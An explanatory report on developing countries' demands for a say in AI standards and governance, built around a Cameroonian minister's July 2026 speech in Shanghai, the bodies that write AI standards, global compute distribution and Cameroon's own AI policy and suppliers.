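# The Global South's demand for a say in AI governance: Cameroon's speech in Shanghai and the bodies that set the rules

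## What AI standards are, and how far developing countries are absent from making them

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from statutes with heavy fines to declarations that ministers sign at summits, and it includes technical documents that few people outside industry read. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* describes standards as a way to turn abstract principles into specifications that an organisation can follow and an auditor can check.

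A small number of countries do most of the work of setting AI standards, and governments elsewhere object. Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, Minette Libom Li Likeng, raised this objection in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, saying that developing countries must help set the standards. How far the objection holds depends on which countries are considered and how "standard" is defined.

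### Which countries belong to the Global South

"Global South" is a political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It has no agreed list of members, and some researchers prefer "Global Majority" for much the same group.

People define the Global South differently. In August 2026, the London think tank Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counted all 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, as countries of the Global South. Many people would dispute the inclusion of Russia, one of the founding members. Russia sits with the Eastern European Group at the UN and has never belonged to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries there.

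China is the harder case because it calls itself a developing country but also leads in AI. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). If China belongs to the Global South, the Global South already includes one of the two strongest countries in AI. The complaint about exclusion only makes sense for other countries, like Cameroon, that buy AI systems and have little influence over the firms and governments that shape them.

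### Three things that people call AI standards

A technical standard is a published document, usually voluntary, that specifies how a product or process should be built, tested or managed. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and what records to keep. A joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote it. Both bodies' members are national standards organisations, and experts from companies do much of the drafting.

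Government rules on AI are legally binding. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the European Union's AI Act in 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some, and places strict duties on suppliers of high-risk systems. Companies that break it face fines.

Political principles are statements of intent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed its AI Principles in 2019. They call for transparency, safety and accountability, among other things, but governments that endorse them take on no legal duty. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that this approach is weak because organisations can follow such principles selectively or ignore them.

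In the same report, UNCTAD uses the word "standard" loosely. It calls the OECD text the first set of intergovernmental "standards" on AI, and it calls a 2021 Recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, the first global standard on AI ethics. An engineer would call neither of them a standard. The difference matters to a government that wants more influence, because a seat in one body brings no vote in another. UNESCO's member states, including Cameroon, adopted the ethics Recommendation, but this gave none of them a say over the text of ISO/IEC 42001.

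### How a voluntary standard comes to bind a country that did not write it

Few of the documents that international bodies have written specifically about AI have legal force. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of an expert advisory body, lists 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding. It also lists 27 older instruments that may apply to AI, of which 23 are binding, including the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

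That agreement gives voluntary standards much of their influence. A WTO member that regulates a product must base its regulation on the relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows the standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that departs from the standard loses this presumption and may have to defend its choice before a WTO panel.

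The rule can work in a poorer country's favour. In 2002 Peru won a case against the European Union, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier. The standard was voluntary, but the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU should have based its regulation on it.

The agreement does not require a country to regulate AI. It covers goods, so it fits a medical scanner with built-in software better than an AI service delivered over the internet. It also says that developing countries should not be expected to base their regulations on international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. But a government needs lawyers and engineers to use that exception, and many of the countries concerned lack them.

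References in domestic law have a more direct effect. The EU AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Suppliers may prove compliance another way, but that costs more and is riskier, so most will probably follow the standard. The Act applies to anyone who sells into the EU, so a software firm in Douala with a customer in Lyon would in practice have to work to standards that European committees wrote.

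Public purchasing has a similar effect without any law on AI. A ministry or hospital that cannot test a product itself asks bidders for a certificate that refers to a standard. Finally, a product arrives with default settings for its languages, its thresholds, what it records and where it sends the data. Buyers can often change these settings, but many never do.

The following case is invented, but each step follows ordinary practice. A public hospital in Yaoundé, Cameroon's capital, wants software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It cannot test such software, so its tender asks for a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU law. A European manufacturer has the mark. To get it, the manufacturer paid an inspection body to audit how it designs its software and handles risk. The auditors used two ISO standards, one on quality management for medical devices and one on risk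 management. EU medical device law gives the European versions of both the same presumption of compliance that the AI Act gives to its own harmonised standards.

The hospital buys the software, which flags an X-ray as suspicious if its score is above a threshold chosen by the manufacturer. The World Health Organization, which has recommended such software since 2021, advises health services to calibrate the threshold for their own patients. The hospital has nobody to do this, so it keeps the manufacturer's setting.

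Although no Cameroonian law required any of this, foreign documents determined which products could compete for the contract, and a company's default setting now determines which patients go on to a further test. The CE mark covers the uses the manufacturer declared. It does not show that the software works well on patients in Central Africa or on images from an old X-ray machine.

Taking part in an ISO committee might improve the standards on quality and risk over several years, but it would not change the threshold. To address the threshold, Cameroon would need a rule that hospitals validate such software locally, and staff who can do this.

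### The count of 118 countries

The figure most often used to support the complaint of exclusion comes from the United Nations report of 2024. The report examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of them.

The seven were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
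- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024).

The gap between regions is very wide. The percentages below follow from the report's figures.

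| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

Cameroon was among the 48 African states on the list. The 118 did not include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia or South Africa, the best-known powers of the Global South, because all five belong to the G20. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were not on the list because they had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The count therefore measures the absence of smaller and poorer states.

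The UNCTAD report's sample is sound evidence that the governments which began writing international texts on AI outside the UN mostly invited each other. It leaves out everything the UN itself has done, including UNESCO's Recommendation and a General Assembly resolution on AI that all member states adopted without opposition in March 2024, as well as regional work such as the African Union's. Several people have nonetheless drawn broader conclusions from it. UN Geneva (2025), in a news item on the report, wrongly wrote that the 118 countries "are missing from global AI governance discussions altogether".

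The choice of sample affects the result in other ways. Only the G7 members were party to all seven initiatives, and no other country could have been, since one of the seven was the G7's own. UNCTAD describes the G20 principles as a follow-up to the OECD's and the Seoul text as a follow-up to Bletchley, so a country outside the earlier process was likely to be outside the later one.

Being party to a text is also a poor measure of influence over it, because a government can sign a declaration whose wording others settled weeks before. For most of the sample, the count records endorsements, so it doesn't distinguish countries that drafted part of a text from those that only signed it.

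The figure of 118 also doesn't show that developing countries have no part in writing AI standards. None of the seven initiatives is a standards committee, and only the Council of Europe's led to a binding treaty. ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, have their own membership lists, which show a different pattern of participation.

Some countries may also have been absent by choice, or because their ministries were short-staffed. Three of the initiatives (the OECD Principles, the G7's process and the Council of Europe convention) are open to newcomers. The United Nations report acknowledges this and accepts that some selectivity made sense while governments were still experimenting, but says that openness may not bring in enough countries fast enough. One could add that a country that joins late accepts the text as it stands. As a result of these absences, the report says,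 the main initiatives have tended to neglect access to computing power, the governance of training data and help with building capacity. UNCTAD adds the environmental damage from mining for AI hardware and the conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Much of this mining and labor takes place in countries that did not help make the rules.

### What has changed since 2024

The count ends in the first half of 2024, and attendance, at least, has improved a great deal since. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325, and the UN held the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Even if every absent state was one of the 118, more than 80 of the 118 must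 have attended.

According to an announcement in the South African trade publication IT-Online, every government would have an equal seat at the meeting, and developing countries would have "full standing to shape outcomes". The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary binds nobody, which makes equal standing easier to grant.

The number of forums has also grown. The list in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes an AI cooperation forum that China held in May 2025 with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Asian security bloc. WAICO followed in July 2026. A new count of absent countries that included such bodies would be well below 118, though it would still show little about who does the drafting.

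Many governments would enter these talks with little prepared. UNCTAD reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. For some of them, rules are not the first concern. At the Shanghai conference in July, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued against starting with regulation, because what countries need before that is the ability to use AI and a part in the AI economy (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

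### Who has the computing power

That ability depends heavily on compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The rest of the world, including Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, shares the remaining 18% or so.

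Epoch AI combined customs records of AI chips crossing borders with data on domestic production, to include the chips that China makes for itself. China's share is probably the least certain figure, because smugglers do not declare chips accurately to customs. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute, with a wide margin of error. No plausible correction would change the position of Africa or most of Latin America.

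A second method is to count cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies such as Amazon and Alibaba rent out computing power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that Oxford researchers did this in 2025 and found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread over 33 countries. South Africa was the only African country among them. The count is easy to repeat from the providers' websites. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses a version of the method, notes that it shows whether a place has a type of chip but not how many, so a country with one modest cluster counts the same as a country with a huge one.

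Ownership matters as well as location, since a data centre in Johannesburg may belong to a company in Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

It is debatable how much this should worry a country like Cameroon. The World Bank finds that Argentina, China and India are the only middle-income countries to have produced notable AI models, and suggests that most developing countries may not need to build their own because they can adapt open ones. That seems right for everyday uses. A hospital, for example, can run X-ray software on an ordinary computer. But the OECD observes that a government can control data centres within its own territory, by enforcing its rules on them and deciding who gets access. A government with no data centres has to rely on its power as a customer, and a country with a small market has little of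 that power.

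## The Shanghai forum of 17 July 2026 and what Cameroon's minister said

Minette Libom Li Likeng spoke at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual conference and trade fair in Shanghai. In 2026 it ran from 17 to 20 July, together with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance that drew representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). President Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, described his message as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance.

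The minister gave her speech at a side event, one of the conference's 158 forums (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026).

### The forum and its hosts

The forum, "Global AI Governance and Sustainable Development: Challenges and Responses", ran for more than three hours on the afternoon of 17 July. Fudan University in Shanghai and its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance hosted it. Alibaba Cloud, which sells computing power in many developing countries, co-organised it. The centre opened at the previous year's conference and has the support of the national and Shanghai governments, according to its own summary of the day, *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026).

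That summary lists ten guests by name. Two represented the governments of developing countries other than China. They were Libom Li Likeng and Sam Sethserey, who directs the information technology department of Cambodia's telecommunications ministry. The others included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, a South Korean member of parliament, a Shanghai official and two Alibaba executives. Researchers from Senegal, Kenya and Cambodia joined the roundtables later in the afternoon.

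Zhao Houlin, a former head of the UN agency ITU, and Nicholas Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, gave keynote speeches. Both co-chair the centre's international advisory board, so they were closer to the hosts than ordinary guests. Dirks warned that companies' incentives do not naturally match the public interest. In the same session, Ding Yu, who runs Alibaba's Qoder business, explained how Qoder builds security into its AI agents.

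### Four accounts of one speech

Neither the minister's office nor the hosts appear to have published a transcript. Her speech is known from four short Chinese accounts.

In *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table, not just as a consumer* (2026), CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reported that Cameroon's minister wanted the Global South to stop being "a passive consumer of foreign technologies" and to stop receiving standards "set without its voice". According to the report, she added that AI governance cannot last unless all countries take an effective part in it. CGTN put none of these remarks in quotation marks, so the wording is the reporter's.

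The only direct quotation from the minister comes from *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, a newspaper under China's industry ministry. The centre republished the article in English as *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). In it the minister warns that AI brings cross-border security risks and that global governance must not marginalise developing countries. She then says, "AI governance requires a collective, inclusive, and genuinely multilateral approach." The newspaper publishes in Chinese, so the quotation has probably been translated twice.

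In the centre's summary, the minister sounds more diplomatic. She asks for inclusive and fair governance, and describes Cameroon's work on infrastructure, data security and training, with attention to gender equality and cultural diversity. She also says she appreciates China's "open cooperation approach". The summary contains nothing about standards or passive consumers.

A fourth version appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in *Steering AI Toward Good and Strengthening the Foundations of Global Governance* (Huang, 2026). In this version, the minister called for partnerships in training, research, knowledge transfer and financing, and for fair access to digital infrastructure and data.

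The accounts are compatible, and a ten-minute speech could easily have contained everything in them. But every writer worked for the Chinese state, the party or the host, and chose what to keep. China wants developing countries to support its own proposals on AI governance, so its media have a reason to favour complaints about the existing order and expressions of thanks to Beijing.

CGTN's report also contains an obvious mistake. Its passage on Dirks's speech describes the founder of the AI company DeepMind as chasing OpenAI in 2020, after the launch of ChatGPT, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Dirks may have made the mistake, but CGTN didn't correct it.

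There is another reason to be cautious about the line on standards. According to *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, Zhao told the same forum that developing countries should do more than consume technology, receive rules and bear risks. This is very close to what CGTN attributed to the minister. In a study the centre released that day, Yao (2026) similarly warned in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that developing countries could long remain data providers, market consumers and rule adopters. Most likely several people were using a common phrase, but a reporter condensing three hours into a page may also have given the minister a sharper version than she had used.

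On the other hand, CGTN had little reason to invent the line, because a complaint about "foreign technologies" applies to Chinese products as well as American ones.

A Cameroonian account could settle the matter, but the only official account of the trip that has appeared does not mention the minister's speech. *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO* (2026), from the country's telecommunications regulator, ART, describes how she signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July, the day before the forum.

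The minister probably asked for developing countries to have a voice in AI standards, but CGTN's report can't be relied on for her exact words.

### What she asked for

"A say" can mean at least four things: a seat at the meetings, a vote, a part in drafting the text, and a part in producing the technology. The minister's reported words support some of these meanings more than others.

| Part of the demand | Closest reported words | Where they appear |
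|---|---|---|
| A seat | Effective participation of all countries; no country at the margins | CGTN, Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* |
| A vote | A "genuinely multilateral approach" | *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* |
| A share in drafting | No more standards "set without its voice" | CGTN |
| A share in production | No longer "a passive consumer"; partnerships in research, training and financing | CGTN, Huang |

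The case for a seat is clear, and a seat is also the easiest request to grant. The UN's dialogue in Geneva earlier that month had shown that a meeting can admit everyone if its outcome is not binding.

The word "multilateral" covers bodies with different voting rules. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote, while at the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on how much money a country has paid in. Cameroon's influence in the two bodies is therefore very different.

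"Voice" is also vague. A standards committee could invite Cameroon to comment on a draft, reject every comment, and still claim to have heard the country. Taking part in drafting means more than being heard, because the people who write the first version of a text decide which problems it covers.

The accounts can be read in two ways on production. A country can stop being a passive consumer without making any AI, by testing products before it buys them or bargaining jointly with its neighbours. Huang's account goes further and includes requests to other governments for research partnerships and finance. Those governments would decide how much to give and on what terms.

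None of the four accounts reports that the minister named a standards body that should change its rules or promised to send Cameroonian experts to one. As reported, she set out a principle and left the choice of forum open.

### The same demand at the opening ceremony

Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, made a similar point to a bigger audience at the opening ceremony on the same day. He said that emerging economies should help to build the future of AI and be "not merely consumers of technology developed elsewhere", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He also called for rules that allow innovation to flourish responsibly.

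Both politicians objected to being mere consumers. Anutin's remedy was to contribute to the technology. He also wanted rules, but in Xinhua's report he did not say who should write them. The Cameroonian speech differs in its demand about standards, for which CGTN is the only source.

As host of the conference, China also issued a 15-point Chair's Statement. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has the full text. The statement is very unlikely to have been a response to the minister's speech. The copy on the website of the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone is time-stamped 13:56 on 17 July, the first of the conference's four days. Her forum met that afternoon. If the stamp shows Beijing time, the statement was public before the forum ended and perhaps before it began. Even if it shows local time in Sierra Leone, which is eight hours behind,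 officials had almost certainly finished the text before she spoke.

Several passages nevertheless touch on her subject. The preamble calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power", stronger language than anything in the accounts of her speech. The stated aim, however, is that countries of the Global South should benefit equally from AI, which they could do without having any influence over it.

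Point 11 refers to "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries", but a small group could still write rules that apply equally to everyone. Point 12 concerns a larger role for developing countries in the global division of labour. People in Kenya and the Philippines already have a role, labelling data for foreign AI companies, so a larger one would mean little unless the kind of work changes.

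Point 14 calls for a standards framework that is "consensus-based, scientific, transparent and inclusive", and for countries to recognise one another's standards. Consensus means that no member maintains a formal objection, so it gives a small country real power if it has a delegate in the room who understands the draft. Mutual recognition mainly helps countries that already have standards and laboratories to be recognised. For Cameroon, it would make imports cheaper to approve. The statement does not propose who should sit on the committees or who should pay for poorer countries to attend.

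China's planning agency came somewhat closer. An action plan it released at the conference includes a "Joint Development of Rules and Standards Initiative", with new mechanisms to align countries' standards, according to *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*. The newspaper gives no details of membership or voting. Aligning standards that others have already written also gives countries less say than writing them together.

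### The host's index of AI governance

The centre used the forum to publish its own work, including a tool that helps ethics committees review research, a casebook on small companies in Shanghai and a set of reports. It also published an index that ranks 40 economies on AI governance from what its subtitle calls a "Global South perspective". The full version is in Chinese, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, and the centre's English summary is *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*.

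The method is public. The index has four dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Below them are 11 groups of indicators, and below those are 37 single indicators, with data up to May 2026. The researchers rescaled each indicator so that the lowest country in the sample scores 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

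They first took logarithms of the indicators on which a few countries were far ahead of the rest, to reduce the gap. They then averaged the indicators in each group, the groups in each dimension, and finally the four dimensions. They estimated a country's missing values from the most similar countries.

The United States came first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4. France followed with 57.6, then Canada, Britain, Germany, India and Japan. The average score was 39.3. The United States led on capability with 95.9, France on responsibility with 79.7 and China on inclusiveness with 75.1. The full ranking appears only as a chart, and the text mentions no African country.

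Little of the index concerns the minister's demand. Participation in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards is one of four indicators in the openness group, which makes up half of the responsibility dimension, itself a quarter of the total. The indicator so determines 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 of the final score, or about 3%. Two more indicators in the group count the international principles and initiatives on AI that a country has joined, and the multilateral initiatives for the South that it has led. Together, the three indicators determine about 9% of the score.

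The Southern perspective consists mostly of indicators of what a country does for the South. An economy earns points if its cloud companies serve many developing countries, its researchers publish with colleagues there, or it finances digital infrastructure there. These indicators are useful, but they measure suppliers and donors, so a government that receives the infrastructure and regulates it well earns no points under them for doing so.

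China's lead on inclusiveness rests partly on two questionable indicators, the share of a donor's aid that is untied and the share of promised money that it pays out. The centre lists OECD data as the source for both, but China does not report its aid to the OECD, so its values are presumably estimates. The centre does not explain how it reached them. The text also takes "untied" to mean free of political conditions, and says China is known for such aid. In OECD usage, aid is untied if the recipient may spend it on suppliers from any country, so a loan without political conditions is still tied if the borrower must hire the lender's companies.

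Size also matters a good deal. China came first on 12 of the 37 indicators, and at least half of those 12 are totals that tend to grow with a country's size, such as the volume of data, the number of AI papers and renewable energy capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that good AI governance is independent of economic size.

Chen Zhimin, the centre's executive director, told CGTN that the forum's reports were meant "to showcase the perspective and stands of China and the Global South" (Wu, 2026, *World AI Conference*). The index is best read as an argument for China's approach, though others can check some of its numbers.

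The Global Index on Responsible AI is an alternative with much wider coverage, comparing 135 countries on matters linked to human rights, such as labour, inclusion and safety. A network of 135 regional experts helped to build it, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The Fudan index comes closest to measuring influence over international texts because it counts the initiatives each country has led. China ranked first on that count. But the count credits the countries that launch a text, and testing the minister's complaint would also require knowing whether countries like Cameroon had changed the wording of texts that others launched.

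### Does access have to come before participation?

The Fudan researchers describe their four dimensions as a ladder. Capability is the lowest rung, and they write that talk of governance is feeble without it. Several speakers at the forum also thought that something had to come before a say in governance, though they disagreed about what.

Zhao put electricity and connectivity first. He said that about 6 billion people use the internet and some 2.2 billion, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, do not (*China Daily*, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). A country without reliable power and affordable internet can hardly train its own models, build an AI industry or take part in AI governance on an equal footing.

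The argument is convincing for models and industries, since data centres need power, but much weaker for governance. A delegation to a standards committee needs a few engineers, money for their salaries and travel, and instructions from their government. It can work well even when half the country is offline. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, a modest form of participation, although the Oxford count of cloud regions found AI chips in none of them.

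Zhao's phrase "on an equal footing" is easier to defend. To argue from results in a committee, a delegate needs to have tested a system, not just read about it. Zhao also did not want developing countries to wait. In the same speech, he said they should become co-creators of governance, and he named standards as one of three priorities, along with connectivity and partnership.

Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at the host centre, go further in *The Differentiated Global South*, writing that the basis of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". Getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, they argue, but inclusive governance depends on whether those countries can evaluate models, regulate public purchasing, build datasets and get access to computing power. They note that Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American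 total.

Cai and Guan are right that a signature alone is worth little. But "provision" depends on a provider, who usually chooses what to provide. A country without influence over that choice may receive a data centre when it needed a testing laboratory. Cai and Guan seem aware of this danger, because they also recommend contract terms that prevent a country from becoming locked in to one supplier, though somebody has to negotiate those terms. They also argue that developing countries have a "limited but meaningful agency", rather than merely receiving rules, and can increase that agency by acting through bodies such as the African Union.

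Organisations outside the Chinese institutions have taken different positions. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the UN dialogue in Geneva that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion. The capabilities listed in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) include those needed to test, evaluate and verify AI systems. In a joint statement at the same meeting, two networks of civil society groups asked for fairer access to resources and stronger participation by the Global South to come together rather than one after the other, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*.

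The hospital in Yaoundé from the earlier example had access to its X-ray software, but it had nobody to adjust the threshold and no contract requiring the manufacturer to do it.

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI researcher, came closest to addressing this problem. According to the centre's summary, he said that an equal dialogue between strong and weak countries depends first on improving the negotiating skills of the weak. Improving those skills costs little by the standards of AI policy. A ministry that employs a few good lawyers and engineers can insist on local testing in a tender, or notice a harmful clause in a draft standard, even if it owns no AI chips.

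Ndiaye said that support from highly capable countries is essential, but those are the countries that Senegal or Cameroon would be negotiating with. In *Senegalese AI Expert* (2026), an interview given at the forum and published by the centre, he praised China's openness and saw great opportunities for Africa in working with it. He may well be right about the opportunities, but a government would still be wise to get its training in contract negotiation from someone who isn't selling to it.

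Gill, the UN envoy, proposed collecting the experience of developing countries that have built data centres, so that others could make better decisions about budgets, technology, suppliers and consultants. Buyers are in a stronger position when they know what other countries paid, regardless of who trained them.

Sam Sethserey of Cambodia rejected the idea that money decides which countries lead in AI. According to CGTN, he said the leaders should be the countries that can build public trust. Trust affects whether people use a system, and a government can earn it without great wealth. But there is little support so far for the claim as a prediction about leadership. The Fudan index draws on an international opinion survey in which people in emerging economies are generally more positive about AI than people in some rich countries, yet most emerging economies score low on capability. Sam may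 have meant confidence in how a government uses AI, which is different from general enthusiasm for the technology.

Khaled Ghedira, from the African Scientific Research and Innovation Council, quoted an American colleague's saying that America invents, Europe regulates and the rest consume. He said the newer version puts China beside America as an inventor. He hoped all countries would instead "co-create, co-regulate and co-consume" through cooperation like the UN-backed training network the roundtable was discussing. He gave the more modest example of a network of about 40 African institutions that has trained teachers from 11 countries. Such training may eventually produce people who can create and regulate AI, but it gives no country a part in regulating it now.

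"Access first" is therefore wrong as a general rule. Electricity and computing power limit what a country can build, but they do not determine whether it can send a competent delegate to a committee or write a demanding contract. Waiting also puts a country at a disadvantage, because standards committees continue to work in the meantime.

The stronger objection to early participation is that it takes up scarce staff. If a ministry has five engineers who understand AI and sends one to follow a standards committee for several years, four are left to test products, write tenders and advise on laws. Whether that is a good use of the engineer's time depends on which systems the country buys, who supplies them and what its laws already require.

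## Cameroon's own AI policy and suppliers

Cameroon has a draft AI strategy and a recent data protection law, but no law specifically on AI. Chinese companies built much of its network, and its government and state telecoms company have been talking to possible partners from several other countries.

### A strategy still in draft

Libom Li Likeng unveiled the National AI Strategy in July 2025, at the end of two days of national consultations in Yaoundé. Tih (2025) reported in *Cameroon Maps Path to National AI Strategy After Two-Day Conference* that the government promised to turn the recommendations into policy. The government's contact point added an official summary, *Cameroon’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (SNIA)* (2026), to the OECD's policy database in April 2026. Cameroon aims to become Africa's leading AI hub by 2040, with 60,000 people trained, 12,000 jobs created, and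 AI contributing 0.8% to 1.2% of GDP.

The plans include:

- a national AI authority, a presidential council on AI and a framework law
- a central store of government data
- a language model for Cameroon's own languages, with the working name "GPT Cameroon"
- 15 regional computing sites that run on solar power
- five centres of excellence, and an AI network for Central Africa.

The strategy would train 4,000 people a year and so take 15 years to reach 60,000. Training would have had to start in 2025 to finish by 2040. The 12,000 jobs would be enough for one in five of the people trained.

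More than a year later, the government had not finished the text. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications describes the 2025–2035 strategy as "under finalisation" in *Cameroon presentation on WSIS+20 Outcomes Implementation*, an undated set of slides for a UN review of digital policy. The ministry sensibly adds that the strategy's targets "should be reported separately from achieved results". The cabinet discussed AI on 30 July 2026, and the Prime Minister's communiqué still described a strategy in development, according to *PM Instructs Completion Of National Strategy* (2026) in the state-owned Cameroon Tribune. In October the minister told a summit in Seoul that her government was finalising a draft, the newspaper reported in *Développement économique* (2026).

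The ministry says its AI policy is still at an "early implementation stage", with awareness campaigns, some training, and experiments in public services. The OECD entry lists no budget. The nearest figure in the ministry's slides is CFAF 250 billion (about €380 million) for the digital programme in the 2020–2030 national development strategy, which covers far more than AI. Ntoubia and Atangana, writing for the Nkafu Policy Institute, a Cameroonian think tank, warn that the targets face significant structural constraints.

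The communiqué of July 2026 is a better guide to what the government wants. The research minister proposed a national high-performance computing centre and presented funding proposals. Libom Li Likeng listed dependence on foreign technologies among the country's problems and called for common standards and the gradual introduction of proven systems. *Artificial Intelligence: Gov’t Engages On Harnessing* (Amabo, 2026) reports that, speaking about the meeting, she said the president had decided Cameroon would not be a "passive follower" in AI. This is close to the "passive consumer" line that CGTN had attributed to her in Shanghai two weeks earlier, and makes that line more credible. Her remarks in Yaoundé do not confirm the line about standards, because the common standards she called for there appear to be domestic.

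### Data protection and other law

Cameroon's main law in this area is Law No. 2024/017 of 23 December 2024 on the protection of personal data. It regulates what companies and public bodies may do with this data, restricts transfers abroad and provides for a supervisory authority. Organisations had until June 2026 to comply.

The law applies to AI systems that process personal data, such as the X-ray software in the Yaoundé hospital. It does not cover other questions, such as whether the software is accurate enough to use or who is responsible for a missed case of tuberculosis, though the planned framework law on AI might. The ministry says that data protection in Cameroon has been "recently strengthened" but still needs work on compliance and institutional capacity.

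A month after the compliance deadline, Libom Li Likeng told the cabinet that the country needed a legal framework to define responsibilities, protect data and safeguard public order. When she signed the WAICO agreement earlier that month, ART, the telecoms regulator, had also said that the country was still building its legal and institutional framework.

These gaps weaken Cameroon in negotiations because its delegates have little domestic law to defend. Delegates whose governments already have rules can ask other countries to accommodate those rules, as the European Union's delegates do. But having little law of its own also leaves Cameroon free to copy whatever works elsewhere.

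### Networks, electricity and data centres

According to the ministry, Cameroon has more than 20,000 km of optical fibre and four submarine cables. Its 4G networks cover 75.4% of the population, but only 46.3% of people used the internet in 2024. At least 29% of Cameroonians therefore live within reach of a 4G signal and stay offline, which more masts would not change. The price of data and phones probably explains much of this. (The slides also give 46.3 as Cameroon's score out of 100 on an index of digital development, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

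Electricity is another limit. About seven in ten Cameroonians have it, but the share is far lower in the countryside, and the ministry lists energy among its main difficulties. This is presumably why the plan for regional computing sites includes solar panels.

The Chinese company Huawei built much of Cameroon's fibre backbone, with loans from the Export-Import Bank of China. Its former subsidiary Huawei Marine laid two submarine cables from the port of Kribi, one to Lagos and one to Fortaleza in Brazil. The cable to Brazil belongs to Camtel, Cameroon's state operator, and China Unicom, a Chinese state company. Huawei also supplied the police with a national video surveillance system.

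Cameroon has some computing capacity of its own. In July 2025 the minister visited a data centre in Douala owned by the local company ST Digital and praised its "sovereign cloud" and AI equipment. Investir au Cameroun headlined its article *Cameroon Taps ST Digital to Lead National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, but in the article the minister said only that the company had "the potential to become a strategic partner". ST Digital still has to buy its AI chips abroad.

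### Several suppliers at once

In July 2026 the head of Camtel, Judith Yah Sunday, received a delegation from the American cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). They discussed cloud computing, satellite technology and AI, and a representative of the US embassy attended, according to Cameroun24's *Camtel, AWS et WAICO* (2026). The talks were exploratory, and neither side announced an agreement, a sum or a timetable. It was unclear whether AWS would store Cameroonian data in the country. At about the same time, the minister was in Shanghai making Cameroon a founding member of WAICO.

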